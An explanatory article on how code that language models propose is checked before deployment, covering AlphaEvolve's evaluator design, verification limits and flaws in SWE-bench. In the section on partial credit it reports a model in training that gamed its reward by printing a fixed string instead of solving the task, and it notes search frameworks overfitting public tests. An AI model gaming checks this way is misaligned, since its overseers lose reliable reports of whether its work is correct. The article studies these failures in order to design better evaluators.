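# Checking the correctness of code changes proposed by language models before deployment

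## How a proposed code change is run, scored and accepted

Engineers can ask a large language model to speed up a function, repair a bug or close a security hole in software that people already rely on. The model's code can look right and still be wrong, so companies and researchers run automated checks on it before it goes into use. Some checks only compile the code and run a few tests. Others compare its output with that of an older program, time it on the chip it will run on, or prove mathematically that it behaves as intended.

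A *candidate* is a program, or an edit to a program, that a model has proposed and nobody has yet accepted. The *evaluator*, also called the test harness, is the code that runs a candidate, checks it and returns a verdict or a set of scores. In many systems, the evaluator both filters out bad code and produces scores that guide the model's next attempt. These two uses have different requirements, which accounts for much of the difficulty in designing an evaluator.

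### AlphaEvolve's cycle

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that improves programs by trial and selection. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) described the original version. The system became generally available to Google's cloud customers on 9 July 2026 (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*). *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) calls systems of this kind evolutionary coding agents. Each has a task with an executable evaluator, a stored population of candidates, one or more language models that modify them, and a search procedure that picks which candidates to build on.

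The user supplies a working seed program and an evaluator. Comment lines in the seed mark the blocks that the model may rewrite, and the rest stays fixed. The evaluator is usually a Python function that runs the program and returns one or more numbers, where higher is always better. In a tutorial from Google, the task is to place 26 circles inside a unit square, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The seed arranges the circles in rings. The scoring code is outside the markers, so the model can propose any arrangement but cannot change how the evaluator scores it.

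AlphaEvolve then repeats six steps, which Novikov and colleagues give as six lines of pseudo-code:

1. Sample a parent program from the database, together with a few other programs that serve as inspiration.
2. Build a prompt from those programs, their scores, the instructions and any background the user has provided.
3. Generate a diff. The model replies with an edit in two parts: a stretch of existing code, which must match the parent exactly, and the new code that replaces it. For short programs the user can ask for a full rewrite instead.
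4. Apply the diff to the parent, which yields a child program.
5. Execute the evaluator on the child. In the circle problem a valid child scores the sum of its radii. A child with overlapping circles scores minus infinity, and the evaluator attaches an explanation that later prompts can include.
6. Store the child in the database with its scores, so that it can become a parent in turn.

The database keeps more than the current best program. It combines ideas from MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best program of each of several kinds, and from island models, in which separate populations develop side by side, so a mediocre program with an unusual idea can survive and lead to something better later. When Novikov and colleagues instead gave the model the same initial program every time, results were clearly worse on both problems they tried, one in matrix multiplication and one in sphere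 packing.

The model proposes varied edits, and the evaluator's scores determine which few survive. Pelleriti and colleagues recorded 121 runs of four open frameworks of this type, with 100 iterations per run, and traced each run's best program back to its seed. The median chain of ancestors was six steps long on mathematical tasks and four on programming-contest tasks. Most of the remaining iterations went to branches that contributed nothing to the final program.

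In the cloud product, according to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, Google runs the models, the prompt builder and the database, while the customer designs the evaluator. The customer also hosts the evaluator, on any machine that can measure the result, and sends back the scores with any diagnostic notes that may help the model with later attempts. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* lists four states for each candidate: initialized, generating, evaluating and completed. A completed candidate has scores in the database but has not necessarily been accepted. A run covers 100 programs by default and can cover up to 100,000. The payments company Klarna went through nearly 6,000 in three weeks.

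### Agents that edit a repository

A coding agent such as OpenAI's Codex works on one copy of a project instead of a population of copies. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that the agent software sends the user's request to the model, which outputs either an answer or a tool call, such as a shell command. The software runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The turn ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool call. *HAFixAgent* (2025), a bug-repair system, has the same structure. The model issues a shell command in every round, a container runs it, and the software parses the compiler and test results. The loop stops on success or when it reaches a limit on steps, cost or time.

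If only the latest version of the code is kept, a later edit can break code that worked. In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) measured how often this happens on 30 small Python repair tasks. They made a 7-billion-parameter model revise its code three times, whether or not the code already worked. When the model was given accurate, up-to-date test output, 82.0% of programs were correct after one revision and 67.3% after two, even though the share of runs that had been correct at some point rose to 84.7%.

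Their arithmetic is simple. Let *q* be the probability that the current program is correct, α the chance that a revision repairs a wrong program, and β the chance that it breaks a correct one. The expected change in correctness from one more revision is

(1 − *q*)α − *q*β,

which turns negative once *q* exceeds α/(α + β). If revisions repair 30% of wrong programs and break 10% of correct ones, another round does harm on average as soon as *q* passes 0.75. Real agents can stop when their tests pass, and this model was small, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The inequality applies to any of them.

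Outdated feedback makes a model more likely to break correct code. In a second experiment, Gao and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter model correct programs, each with a failure report from an earlier, broken version. The model broke 34 of the 135 programs, compared with 4 when the report described the current code. AlphaEvolve's database offers some protection against this, because each program keeps its own scores and a bad new version does not overwrite the program it came from.

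A repository agent also runs tests itself to get feedback, but those results don't count toward acceptance. In *SWE-PolyVision* (2026), a benchmark of repository tasks that involve images, the agent may edit, run tests and submit a patch. The benchmark then discards the agent's container, starts a clean one with no network access, applies the patch to the original code and runs tests that the agent never had access to. The patch succeeds only if it applies and every target check passes.

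### Three gates and a cascade

In its 2026 documentation, *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve*, Google Cloud recommends that customers build the evaluator as three gates in a fixed order: validation, verification and evaluation.

Validation inspects the code without running its core logic. It covers syntax, compilation and forbidden operations, and can include policy checks such as a review of outside libraries. If a candidate fails, the harness skips the remaining gates and returns a very large penalty, such as −10¹². This saves time and prevents unsafe code from running.

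Verification runs the candidate in an isolated environment against unit and functional tests, and the harness counts how many pass. Google Cloud uses "evaluation" narrowly to mean measuring whatever the user wants to improve, such as running time, memory use or forecasting error. Only code that is safe to run and that verification has shown to be correct should reach this step. The harness then returns an overall score, the separate measurements behind it, and text such as error logs for use in later prompts.

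Ordering the tests can also save computing time. Novikov and colleagues describe an *evaluation cascade*, in which the user arranges test cases by increasing difficulty and a candidate moves on only if its earlier results are promising enough. New candidates also run at small scale first. If a full evaluation takes ten minutes and a one-second test eliminates nine candidates in ten, a thousand candidates need about 17 hours of computing instead of 167. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* recommends a limit of roughly ten minutes for a single evaluation and a cascade for anything longer, although Novikov and colleagues considered it feasible to spend about 100 compute-hours on one candidate.

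A cascade can discard good programs. An algorithm that takes a long time to set up is slow on small inputs even if it is faster than the alternatives on large ones, so an early stage that uses small inputs will drop it. A cascade does not let extra wrong programs through, as long as every program that passes the early stages is still run on the complete final tests.

### Partial credit in the search, a strict pass at the end

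A sorting program that passes four of five tests is wrong, but it is probably a better starting point than one that passes none. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* therefore recommends giving it a score of 0.8 rather than returning an empty result, which would make AlphaEvolve ignore the program. If programs were scored only as pass or fail, all failing programs would tie, and the search could not favour those that pass most tests. The same problem arises when training models on programming tasks. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) explains that an all-or-nothing reward provides no learning signal when none of the model's attempts passes every test, and that several groups have used the share of tests passed instead.

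Partial credit can also reward programs that do not attempt the problem. In one experiment, *Agnostics* (2025) gave a 4-billion-parameter model in training a reward of 1 for passing all tests and 0.2 for a program that ran without an error but gave a wrong answer. The partial reward rose faster than the full one. The model often labelled its answer a draft and wrote a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0". AlphaEvolve does not retrain its model during a search, and credit for merely running is cruder than credit for tests passed. Still, a selection procedure will favour programs that earn easy points if the scoring rule allows it.

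Google Cloud's advice on scoring incorrect programs is not fully consistent. *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends soft penalties even for hard constraints, while *Quantify the optimization target* recommends keeping correctness as a hard gate, outside the reward, so that an incorrect program receives a failure score however fast it is. The two can be reconciled if every incorrect program scores below every correct one. A weighted average does not guarantee this. If the share of tests passed and speed, both on a scale from 0 to 1, have equal weight, a program that fails one test in five but has the top speed scores 0.9, while a correct program with a speed of 0.6 scores 0.8. If incorrect programs are instead scored by the share of tests they pass, and correct programs by 1 plus their speed, the same two programs score 0.8 and 1.6. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* gives an equivalent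 rule for games, where points scored within a match may break ties but must never outweigh a match won.

Even a well-ordered score only guides the search. Accepting a change needs a separate decision that treats a score of 0.8 as failure and preferably uses tests that played no part in the search. Pelleriti and colleagues re-scored programs for contest tasks on the contest organisers' private tests. Two of the four frameworks had overfitted to the public tests on at least 30% of the problems in the comparison. On one problem, the framework ShinkaEvolve improved its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests. At the software company JetBrains, an AlphaEvolve customer, engineers keep control of the benchmark, the review and the release, according to its director of engineering, Dmitrii Batkovich.

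### What it means for a check to be wrong

A short example fixes the remaining vocabulary. The *specification* is the statement of what a program must do. For a sorting function it might read: return every element of the input list, as many times as it occurs there, in ascending order. A model proposes this candidate:

```python
def sort(xs):
    if not xs:
        return []
    p = xs[0]
    smaller = [x for x in xs if x < p]
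    larger = [x for x in xs if x > p]
    return sort(smaller) + [p] + sort(larger)
```

The candidate passes all three of the evaluator's tests, which use the empty list, [3, 1, 2] and [5, −1, 4, 0]. On [2, 1, 2], however, it returns [1, 2], because any other element equal to `p` is neither smaller nor larger, so the candidate drops it. When an evaluator passes a wrong candidate like this one, the error is called a *false accept*.

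An *oracle* is the method used to decide whether an output is correct. The three tests use stored answers. The evaluator could instead compare the candidate with a trusted *reference implementation*, such as Python's built-in sorting function, or check a property of the output. A weak property can miss errors. For example, checking only that the output is in ascending order would accept the faulty result [1, 2], as well as a function that always returns an empty list.

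A *false reject* is the opposite error, in which a correct candidate fails. Suppose the task is to sort staff records by age and the specification does not define an order for ties. If the stored answer lists two forty-year-olds in one order, the evaluator will reject a correct function that returns them in the other order.

A *sound* check never declares a wrong program correct, given its stated assumptions. Three tests are not a sound check for sorting. If the specification covered only lists of three digits, trying all 1,000 of them would be a sound check, assuming that the function always gives the same output for the same input and that the tested code is the code that runs later. A useful check must also accept some correct programs, since a check that rejects every program is sound.

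The choice of test inputs affects the result as much as their number. Of the 1,000 possible lists of three digits, 280 contain a repeated digit, so three lists picked at random would miss the bug about 37% of the time. If the evaluator instead draws the three numbers in each list from all 32-bit integers, fewer than one list in a billion contains a repeat, and the faulty function will almost certainly pass even thousands of random tests.

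Adding a second check helps less if it misses the same errors as the first. If two checks each accept 10% of wrong candidates and their errors are independent, 1% of wrong candidates pass both. Gao and colleagues give the joint rate as *f*₁*f*₂ + *D*, where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the separate false-accept rates and *D* measures how far the errors coincide. If neither test suite includes a list with duplicates and both accept exactly the same wrong programs, *D* is 0.09 and the joint rate stays at 10%.

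### Why no evaluator can settle every case

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra observed around 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. One failing input proves a program wrong, but passing tests can't prove that a sorting function is correct, because it accepts infinitely many lists and each test shows only that it works on the list tested.

No procedure that analyses the code can close this gap in general. An evaluator would ideally decide whether a candidate is *functionally equivalent* to its reference, meaning that both give the same output on every permitted input. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, implies that no algorithm can decide this for all programs. The theorem applies to every non-trivial property of what a program computes, meaning any that some programs have and others lack.

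The halting problem implies that no algorithm can always decide whether two programs are equivalent. Suppose *R* is a reference program that always finishes, and *P* is any program with an input *x*. Suppose also that a third program, *Q*, runs *P* on *x*, discards the result, and then does what *R* does. *Q* is equivalent to *R* exactly when *P* finishes on *x*, because otherwise *Q* never returns anything. An algorithm that could always decide whether *Q* is equivalent to *R* would therefore also decide whether *P* halts on *x*, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every program.

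The theorem concerns all programs, so checks that give up some generality are still possible. A checker can accept only a restricted class of programs, such as those without unbounded loops. It can answer "unknown" when it can't decide, or it can require a proof along with the code and verify only the proof. It can also fix the size of the input, which makes equivalence decidable in principle for programs that always finish. Trying every input is still infeasible for most real code, because a list of ten 32-bit integers can take 2³²⁰ different values.

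## Restricting the edit and checking outputs directly

Rice's theorem rules out a general procedure for deciding whether a program is correct, but engineers can sometimes avoid having to decide. They can let the model edit only a part of the program that has no influence on whether the result is correct. Such a change is *correct by construction*, meaning that the result is right whatever the model writes, provided the rest of the program works. Engineers can also check the program's output instead of the program itself. If a program gives 83 and 97 as the factors of 8,051, one multiplication confirms the answer, even if the program is badly written.

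Google has used both methods with AlphaEvolve. Novikov and colleagues describe four changes to Google's computing systems, and the reasons for trusting them differ considerably. Two of the changes are to *kernels*, which are functions that run on a graphics chip (GPU) or on Google's own AI chip (TPU).

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Why Google accepted it as correct | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| The rule by which the Borg scheduler ranks machines | It only ranks machines that Borg already knows can run the job | 0.7% of Google's computing capacity recovered |
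| The rule that picks tile sizes for a kernel used to train Gemini, Google's language model | It changes how the kernel splits a multiplication, not what the kernel computes | Kernel 23% faster on average, training time down 1% |
| An arithmetic circuit in a TPU | The circuit had to pass verification, and its designers validated it | Unnecessary bits removed, no percentage given |
| Compiler-generated code for FlashAttention, a kernel used in most language models | It matched the original on random inputs, and experts then confirmed it for all inputs | Kernel 32% faster, surrounding steps 15% faster |

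### Ranking machines and splitting a multiplication

Borg assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. If a machine runs out of memory while some of its processors are idle, no further job can use those processors, which engineers call stranded. For each job, Borg first finds the machines that are available and able to run it. A scoring function then compares what the job needs with what each machine has free, and Borg picks the machine with the highest score, subject to some other objectives. AlphaEvolve rewrote only the scoring function.

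Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and *m* the share of its free memory. The new score is

−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*).

The last two terms have their smallest sum when *c* and *m* are equal, so the function gives higher scores to machines on which the job would take the same fraction of the free processors and the free memory. A machine scores −3 if the job would take half of each. A machine with the same free processors and four times as much free memory scores −4.875. Borg would choose the first machine and keep the second for a job that needs the memory.

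Even if the scores are poor, the job still goes to a machine that can run it, so the evaluator only had to measure efficiency. It did this in a simulator that replayed historical snapshots of Google's workloads and capacity. The team then tested the winning function on recent workloads that were not used in the search. It beat the existing rule there too, and Google deployed it across the whole fleet. Measurements after deployment agreed with the simulator. On average, the function made use of 0.7% of Google's total computing capacity, which would otherwise have been stranded. By May 2025 it had been in production for more than a year, according to Novikov and colleagues.

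But the guarantee holds only if the function returns a number, does so quickly, and changes nothing else in the scheduler. The published function divides by both *c* and *m*, so a job that requested no memory would cause an error unless Borg rules out such requests beforehand. AlphaEvolve's comment markers limit which lines the model may rewrite, but they don't enforce these conditions when the code runs. Engineers can add a time limit and fall back on the old rule if the new one fails.

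The Gemini change was similar. A large matrix multiplication does not fit into a chip's fastest memory, so the kernel splits it into smaller blocks called tiles. The best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices, the chip and the operations that run alongside. Engineers used to search for a good size again whenever the shapes changed, or spend months writing a rule by hand. AlphaEvolve evolved a rule in days, scoring each candidate by the kernel's running time on real TPUs. The team collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users, gave AlphaEvolve half of them and kept the other half to test whether the rule worked on new shapes. The 23% gain in the kernel and 1% gain overall imply that the kernel accounted for about a twentieth of Gemini's training time.

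The new rule leaves the mathematics unchanged but can alter the last digits of the result, so "correct by construction" is slightly too strong here. Tile size can affect the order in which the kernel adds numbers, and computers round after every addition. In ordinary double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues reported further changes to rules of this type. One set of rules decides which items a cache should discard. After a bad choice, the computer must fetch the item again from slower storage, which takes longer but returns the same data. Another set decides how Google's Spanner database merges its stored files, and the new version cut the data written per request by 20%.

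### Changing the computation itself

The TPU circuit and the FlashAttention code offered no such protection, since a mistake in either could produce wrong numbers.

AlphaEvolve's task was to reduce the area and power consumption of a circuit that engineers had already heavily optimised. It found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. For example, the sum of two 8-bit numbers is at most 510, which fits in 9 bits, so a circuit that reserves a tenth bit for it can drop that bit. The change is safe only if no input ever needs the missing bit. Novikov and colleagues do not name the verification methods the circuit had to pass. The software that turns circuit descriptions into gates had independently found the same simplification. This is some evidence that the change was correct, but it also means the finished chip would have had it anyway, so the benefit was finding it earlier. A later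 AlphaEvolve circuit, which Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean called counterintuitive, is part of the next generation of TPUs.

FlashAttention computes attention, which a language model uses to relate each word of a text to the others. A compiler translates Google's version into lower-level code in several stages, and AlphaEvolve edited that lower-level code directly, for one configuration of one heavily used model. During the search, the evaluator compared every candidate with the unmodified code on random inputs. This test took little enough computation to run each time, but random inputs can miss rare errors. Human experts therefore examined the final version and confirmed that it was correct for all possible inputs. Novikov and colleagues do not explain how the experts did this, so it is hard to judge how reliable the confirmation is.

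### Checking a matrix multiplication algorithm exactly

The circle-packing evaluator described earlier checks only the finished arrangement, not the program that produced it. AlphaEvolve also found an arrangement of 593 equal spheres in eleven dimensions that all touch a central sphere of the same size, one more than the previous record. Verifying this requires checking only the 593 distances to the centre and the 175,528 distances between pairs of spheres.

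Algorithms can also be outputs of this kind if they have a simple enough form, and those for matrix multiplication do. The product of two 2×2 matrices *A* and *B* is a matrix *C* with four entries, each the sum of two products. The top-left entry, for example, is c₁₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁. The usual method therefore takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a scheme with seven, which Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, write as follows:

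```
p₁ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)            p₅ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
p₂ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂            p₆ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁)
p₃ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁            p₇ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)
p₄ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)

c₁₁ = p₅ + p₄ − p₂ + p₆        c₁₂ = p₂ + p₁
c₂₁ = p₆ + p₃                  c₂₂ = p₅ + p₇ + p₁ − p₃
```

To check the scheme, expand the brackets and collect the terms. For c₁₁ this gives:

```
 p₅ =  a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₂₂b₁₁ + a₂₂b₂₂
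 p₄ =  a₁₂b₂₁ + a₁₂b₂₂ − a₂₂b₂₁ − a₂₂b₂₂
−p₂ = −a₁₁b₂₂ − a₁₂b₂₂
 p₆ =  a₂₂b₂₁ − a₂₂b₁₁
```

Everything cancels except a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁, which is the definition of c₁₁. The other three entries work out the same way. This check needs no test inputs, because two formulas with the same coefficients give the same value for all numbers. The scheme is therefore right for every pair of 2×2 matrices.

A computer can do the same with a table. *A*, *B* and *C* have four entries each, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations of one entry from each. The table holds a 1 for the eight combinations in which the product of the *A* and *B* entries is a term in the formula for the *C* entry, and a 0 for the other 56. Mathematicians call this table the matrix multiplication *tensor*. Each of the seven products has its own table. To fill in one cell, the computer multiplies three numbers: the coefficient of the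 *A* entry in the first factor, the coefficient of the *B* entry in the second, and the coefficient of the whole product in the formula for the *C* entry.

The scheme is correct exactly when the seven tables add up to the tensor. For example, the tensor has a 0 in the cell for a₁₁, b₂₂ and c₁₁. In that cell, the table for p₅ has 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, the table for p₂ has 1 × 1 × (−1) = −1, and the other five have 0, so the sum is 0, as required. If the sums match the tensor in every cell, the seven tables are an *exact decomposition* of it. The number of tables is the *rank* of the decomposition, which equals the number of multiplications in the scheme.

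The scheme also works when the entries are matrices, because it always keeps the *A* factor to the left of the *B* factor. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so applying Strassen's scheme at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

### AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for a better decomposition, rather than writing one directly. It started from a standard method that adjusts all the coefficients in small steps to reduce the error. The evaluator ran each candidate program from several random starting points and scored it by the lowest rank it reached and how often it did so. A search like this ends with coefficients such as 0.4998, which almost solve the equations. The evaluator therefore rounded each coefficient to the nearest whole or half number so that the decomposition was exact.

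Nobody had to show that the search program was correct, because an exact check would reject any wrong decomposition it found. One of AlphaEvolve's edits to the program even added random noise to the tensor that the search was trying to match. If an edit like that is a mistake, the search finds nothing useful.

The search programs improved the best known result for 14 combinations of matrix sizes. For 4×4 matrices with complex entries, they found a decomposition with 48 multiplications. Strassen's 49 had been the record among methods of this form for 56 years. The check for a 4×4 decomposition covers 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 cells, which is still trivial for a computer. *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, a 2025 post on the MaplePrimes forum, points out that a method Winograd published in 1968 also needs 48 multiplications, and one by Waksman from 1970 needs 46. Both assume that *ab*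 equals *ba*, which is true of numbers but not of matrices, so neither works on blocks. The tensor check cannot accept them, which would be a false reject if the specification covered only ordinary numbers.

Other researchers could verify the 48-multiplication result and build on it without access to AlphaEvolve. Dumas and colleagues converted it into a version without complex numbers, and their paper has an embedded file that checks it symbolically. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* poses the next step, 47 multiplications, as an open problem. Its checker accepts the coefficient "1/2" but rejects "0.5", because rounded decimals would make the check inexact.

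An exact check doesn't test speed or rounding error. The 48-multiplication scheme saves one multiplication but needs more additions. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive 4x4x4:48 algorithms into practice* (Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, 2026) reduces its other operations to 204, compared with 156 for the best 49-multiplication scheme. When a program applies the schemes repeatedly to smaller and smaller blocks of an *n*×*n* matrix, the 48-multiplication scheme takes about 7.375*n*^2.7925 operations and the 49-multiplication scheme about 5.727*n*^2.8074, so the newer scheme needs fewer operations only when the matrix has more than about 24 million rows. Variants that first re-encode the matrices lower this to several thousand rows, not counting the re-encoding itself. According to the MaplePrimes post, the ordinary method is usually fastest in practice because it uses memory efficiently.

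Schemes that pass the same exact check can also lose different amounts of precision when run on a computer, so *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) offers another version with 48 multiplications. In a November 2026 preprint, OpenAI claims that the lowest possible exponent for matrix multiplication is 9/4. Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that a computer has checked only part of the proof.

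### When the output check is slow

In *AI as a research partner*, Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025) used AlphaEvolve to find *gadgets*, small structures that translate pieces of one computing problem into pieces of another. An existing proof framework turns any valid gadget into a theorem about how hard a problem is, so only the gadget needed checking, though even a simple check can take too long to run thousands of times. They studied the problem of dividing a network into four groups with as many links as possible between groups. Using their best gadget, which has 19 variables, they proved that even finding a division guaranteed to reach 0.987 of the maximum is NP-hard, which means computer scientists do not expect an efficient method to exist. The previous figure was 0.9883.

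Checking large gadgets by brute force was slow, so AlphaEvolve also rewrote the checker and made it 10,000 times faster. The new checker was an unverified program written by a model and might have accepted invalid gadgets. Nagda and colleagues therefore checked the final gadgets again with the original brute-force algorithm. This meant that an error in the fast checker could have wasted their time but not led to a false theorem.

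### Limits of both methods

Restricting the edit protects the correctness of results, but it doesn't guarantee speed or fairness. Suppose ten machines each have 10 processor cores and 40 GB of memory free, and ten small jobs arrive that need 1 core and 4 GB each. A rule that prefers the emptiest machine puts one job on each. Ninety cores are still free, but only nine on each machine, so a job that needs 10 cores on one machine has to wait. The published Borg formula prefers the emptiest machine when a job's processor and memory shares are equal, although the scheduler also has other objectives. Novikov and colleagues report the average capacity recovered, but not how waiting times changed for large and small jobs. The formula is also tailored to Google's workloads, so the gain could shrink as those change, even though every job would still run on a suitable machine.

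The protection also depends on the code around the edit. If Borg wrongly lists a machine as able to run a job, a new ranking may select that machine more often than the old ranking did. A tiling rule is safe only if the kernel works for every tile size the rule can select. If engineers had only used tiles that divide a matrix evenly, a bug in how the kernel handles leftover rows could go unnoticed until a new rule selected a size that doesn't divide it evenly.

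Output checks apply less widely, because few tasks have outputs that take much less computation to check than to produce. Multiplying two *n*×*n* matrices is one such task. In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds proposed testing whether *C* = *AB* by picking a random vector *r* of zeros and ones and comparing *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. This takes about *n*² steps, far fewer than multiplying the matrices. In exact arithmetic, a wrong *C* passes each round at most half the time, so its chance of passing 20 independent rounds is less than one in a million.

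More often, the check covers only part of what the user wants. The logistics company FM Logistic used AlphaEvolve to improve its routing by 10.4%, according to Novikov and colleagues. A short program can confirm that a delivery route visits every stop and add up its length, but it can't easily show that no shorter route exists. Much ordinary software produces no output that can be checked this way. A repaired login page must work for every user and every sequence of clicks, and a correct response to one request doesn't prove that the next will be correct.

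## Test suites for patches to software repositories

Engineers mostly judge changes to ordinary software by running tests. They keep these tests in the same *repository* as the code and run them whenever someone proposes a *patch*, a set of edits to the repository's files.

### How SWE-bench judges a patch

The best-known version of this procedure for language models comes from *SWE-bench* (2023), a benchmark of 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects. Each task starts from an *issue*, in which a user reports a bug or asks for a feature, and from the patch with which the project's developers later resolved it. According to *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey, the benchmark's builders kept only patches that the project had merged, that referred to a real issue and that also changed tests. They then ran the tests before and after the developers' fix, which sorts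 them into two groups:

- *Fail-to-pass tests* fail on the old code and pass after the fix. They check whether the reported problem is gone.
- *Pass-to-pass tests* pass both times. They check whether a patch has broken something that used to work.

The model receives the issue text and the old code, but not the developers' fix. The tests are also hidden, as in SWE-PolyVision, so the model cannot tailor its patch to them or edit them. The evaluator accepts the patch only if every test in both groups passes. It does not consider security or whether the maintainers would want the patch.

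In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which most later studies use. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* equates passing the fail-to-pass tests with solving the issue. That is true only if the tests cover everything the issue requires, but the developers wrote the tests with one particular fix in mind.

### A wrong patch that passes

The task django-11276, from the web framework Django, shows what can go wrong. Django's `escape()` function replaces characters that have a special meaning in HTML with codes, so that a browser displays them as text. Resolving the issue changes the format of these codes. For example, an apostrophe becomes `&#x27;` instead of `&#39;`. Another function, `urlize()`, turns web addresses in text into links. It may receive text that `escape()` has already processed, so it first converts the codes back into characters.

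Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, compared the developers' fix with a patch from the coding agent Trae:

| | Developers' fix | Trae's patch |
|---|---|---|
| `escape()` | Produces the new codes | Produces the new codes |
| `urlize()` | Understands the new codes | Still expects the old codes |
| Developers' test of `escape()` | Passes | Passes |
| New test of the finished link | Passes | Fails |

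With Trae's patch, `urlize()` no longer recognises the code for an apostrophe, so links to addresses containing an apostrophe can be wrong. No test in SWE-bench passes escaped text to `urlize()`, so the benchmark counts the patch as correct. The new test in the last row, which Li and colleagues generated with a language model, runs both functions in sequence and checks the final address.

### Comparing a patch with the developers' fix

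*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examines 877 patches from three agents to find out how common such false accepts are. All the patches had passed on SWE-bench Verified.

The evaluator runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix, so it can miss a patch that breaks something covered by another test file. When Wang and colleagues ran all the tests in each repository, 68 of the 877 patches (7.8%) failed a functional test that the developers' fix passed.

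They then used differential testing, with the developers' fix as the reference implementation. Their tool, PatchDiff, works in four steps:

1. Run the repository's own tests and record the chain of function calls that leads from each test to the code that either patch changed.
2. Select up to ten functions that the tests call directly and that reach the changed code in the fewest steps.
3. Give a language model both patches and the surrounding code, and ask for tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other.
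4. Run each new test 20 times with each patch. Keep it only if it passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the patches, or 29.6%. A difference is not always an error, so Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They could not decide about the other 51, because the issue did not specify the behaviour in which the two patches differed. Half of the 22 wrong patches had passed every test in the repository.

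The agent CodeStory wrote an incorrect patch for the mathematics library SymPy. When users switched off automatic evaluation, creating a point failed with an error about imaginary coordinates, even if there were none. CodeStory's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. This removed the false error, but SymPy then also accepted points with imaginary coordinates.

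Wang and colleagues estimate from their sample that 11.0% of passing patches are wrong, counting only the clear cases. If all 51 undecided patches were also wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%.

### Testing the tests with deliberate mistakes

*Mutation testing* measures the quality of a test suite without waiting for somebody to submit a wrong patch. A tool makes small changes to working code and runs the tests on each altered version, or *mutant*. If a test fails, it has "killed" the mutant. If every test passes, the mutant survives, which means that the tests would miss that mistake. Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders of 50 euros or more:

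```python
def free_delivery(total):
    return total >= 50

def test_free_delivery():
    assert free_delivery(80)
    assert not free_delivery(20)
```

If the tool changes `>=` to `>`, both assertions still hold and the mutant survives. Adding `assert free_delivery(50)` kills it. No test can kill an equivalent mutant, which behaves exactly like the original. For instance, if totals are always whole euros, `total > 49` is equivalent to `total >= 50`. By Rice's theorem, no tool can recognise all equivalent mutants.

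*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao et al., 2026) strengthens the tests of SWE-bench Verified, first with *program slicing* and then with mutants. Slicing finds the lines that can affect a changed line or be affected by it. Suppose a function computes a discount, subtracts it from the price and then writes the date to a log. If a patch changes how the discount is computed, the slice includes the subtraction but not the log entry. The tool finds lines in the slice that no test runs and asks GPT-5 to write tests that run them. To save computing time, the tool searches only within the function or class that the developers' fix changed.

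In the second stage, GPT-5 writes mutants, which are versions of the developers' fix meant to be plausible but wrong. One task involves a data format in which "NO", in any mix of upper and lower case, marks a missing value. GPT-5's version accepted "NO" and "no" but not "No", and it survived because the existing tests used only the two spellings that worked. When a mutant survives, the tool requests a test that rejects it. A majority vote of three model judgements decides whether a mutant behaves differently from the fix. The verdicts matched human ones for 98 of 100 sampled mutants. If a mutant that behaves the same as the fix fails a test, the tool loosens that test.

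Yu and colleagues ran the strengthened tests on 11,041 passing patches from 30 leading agents, and 2,184 of them (19.8%) failed. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

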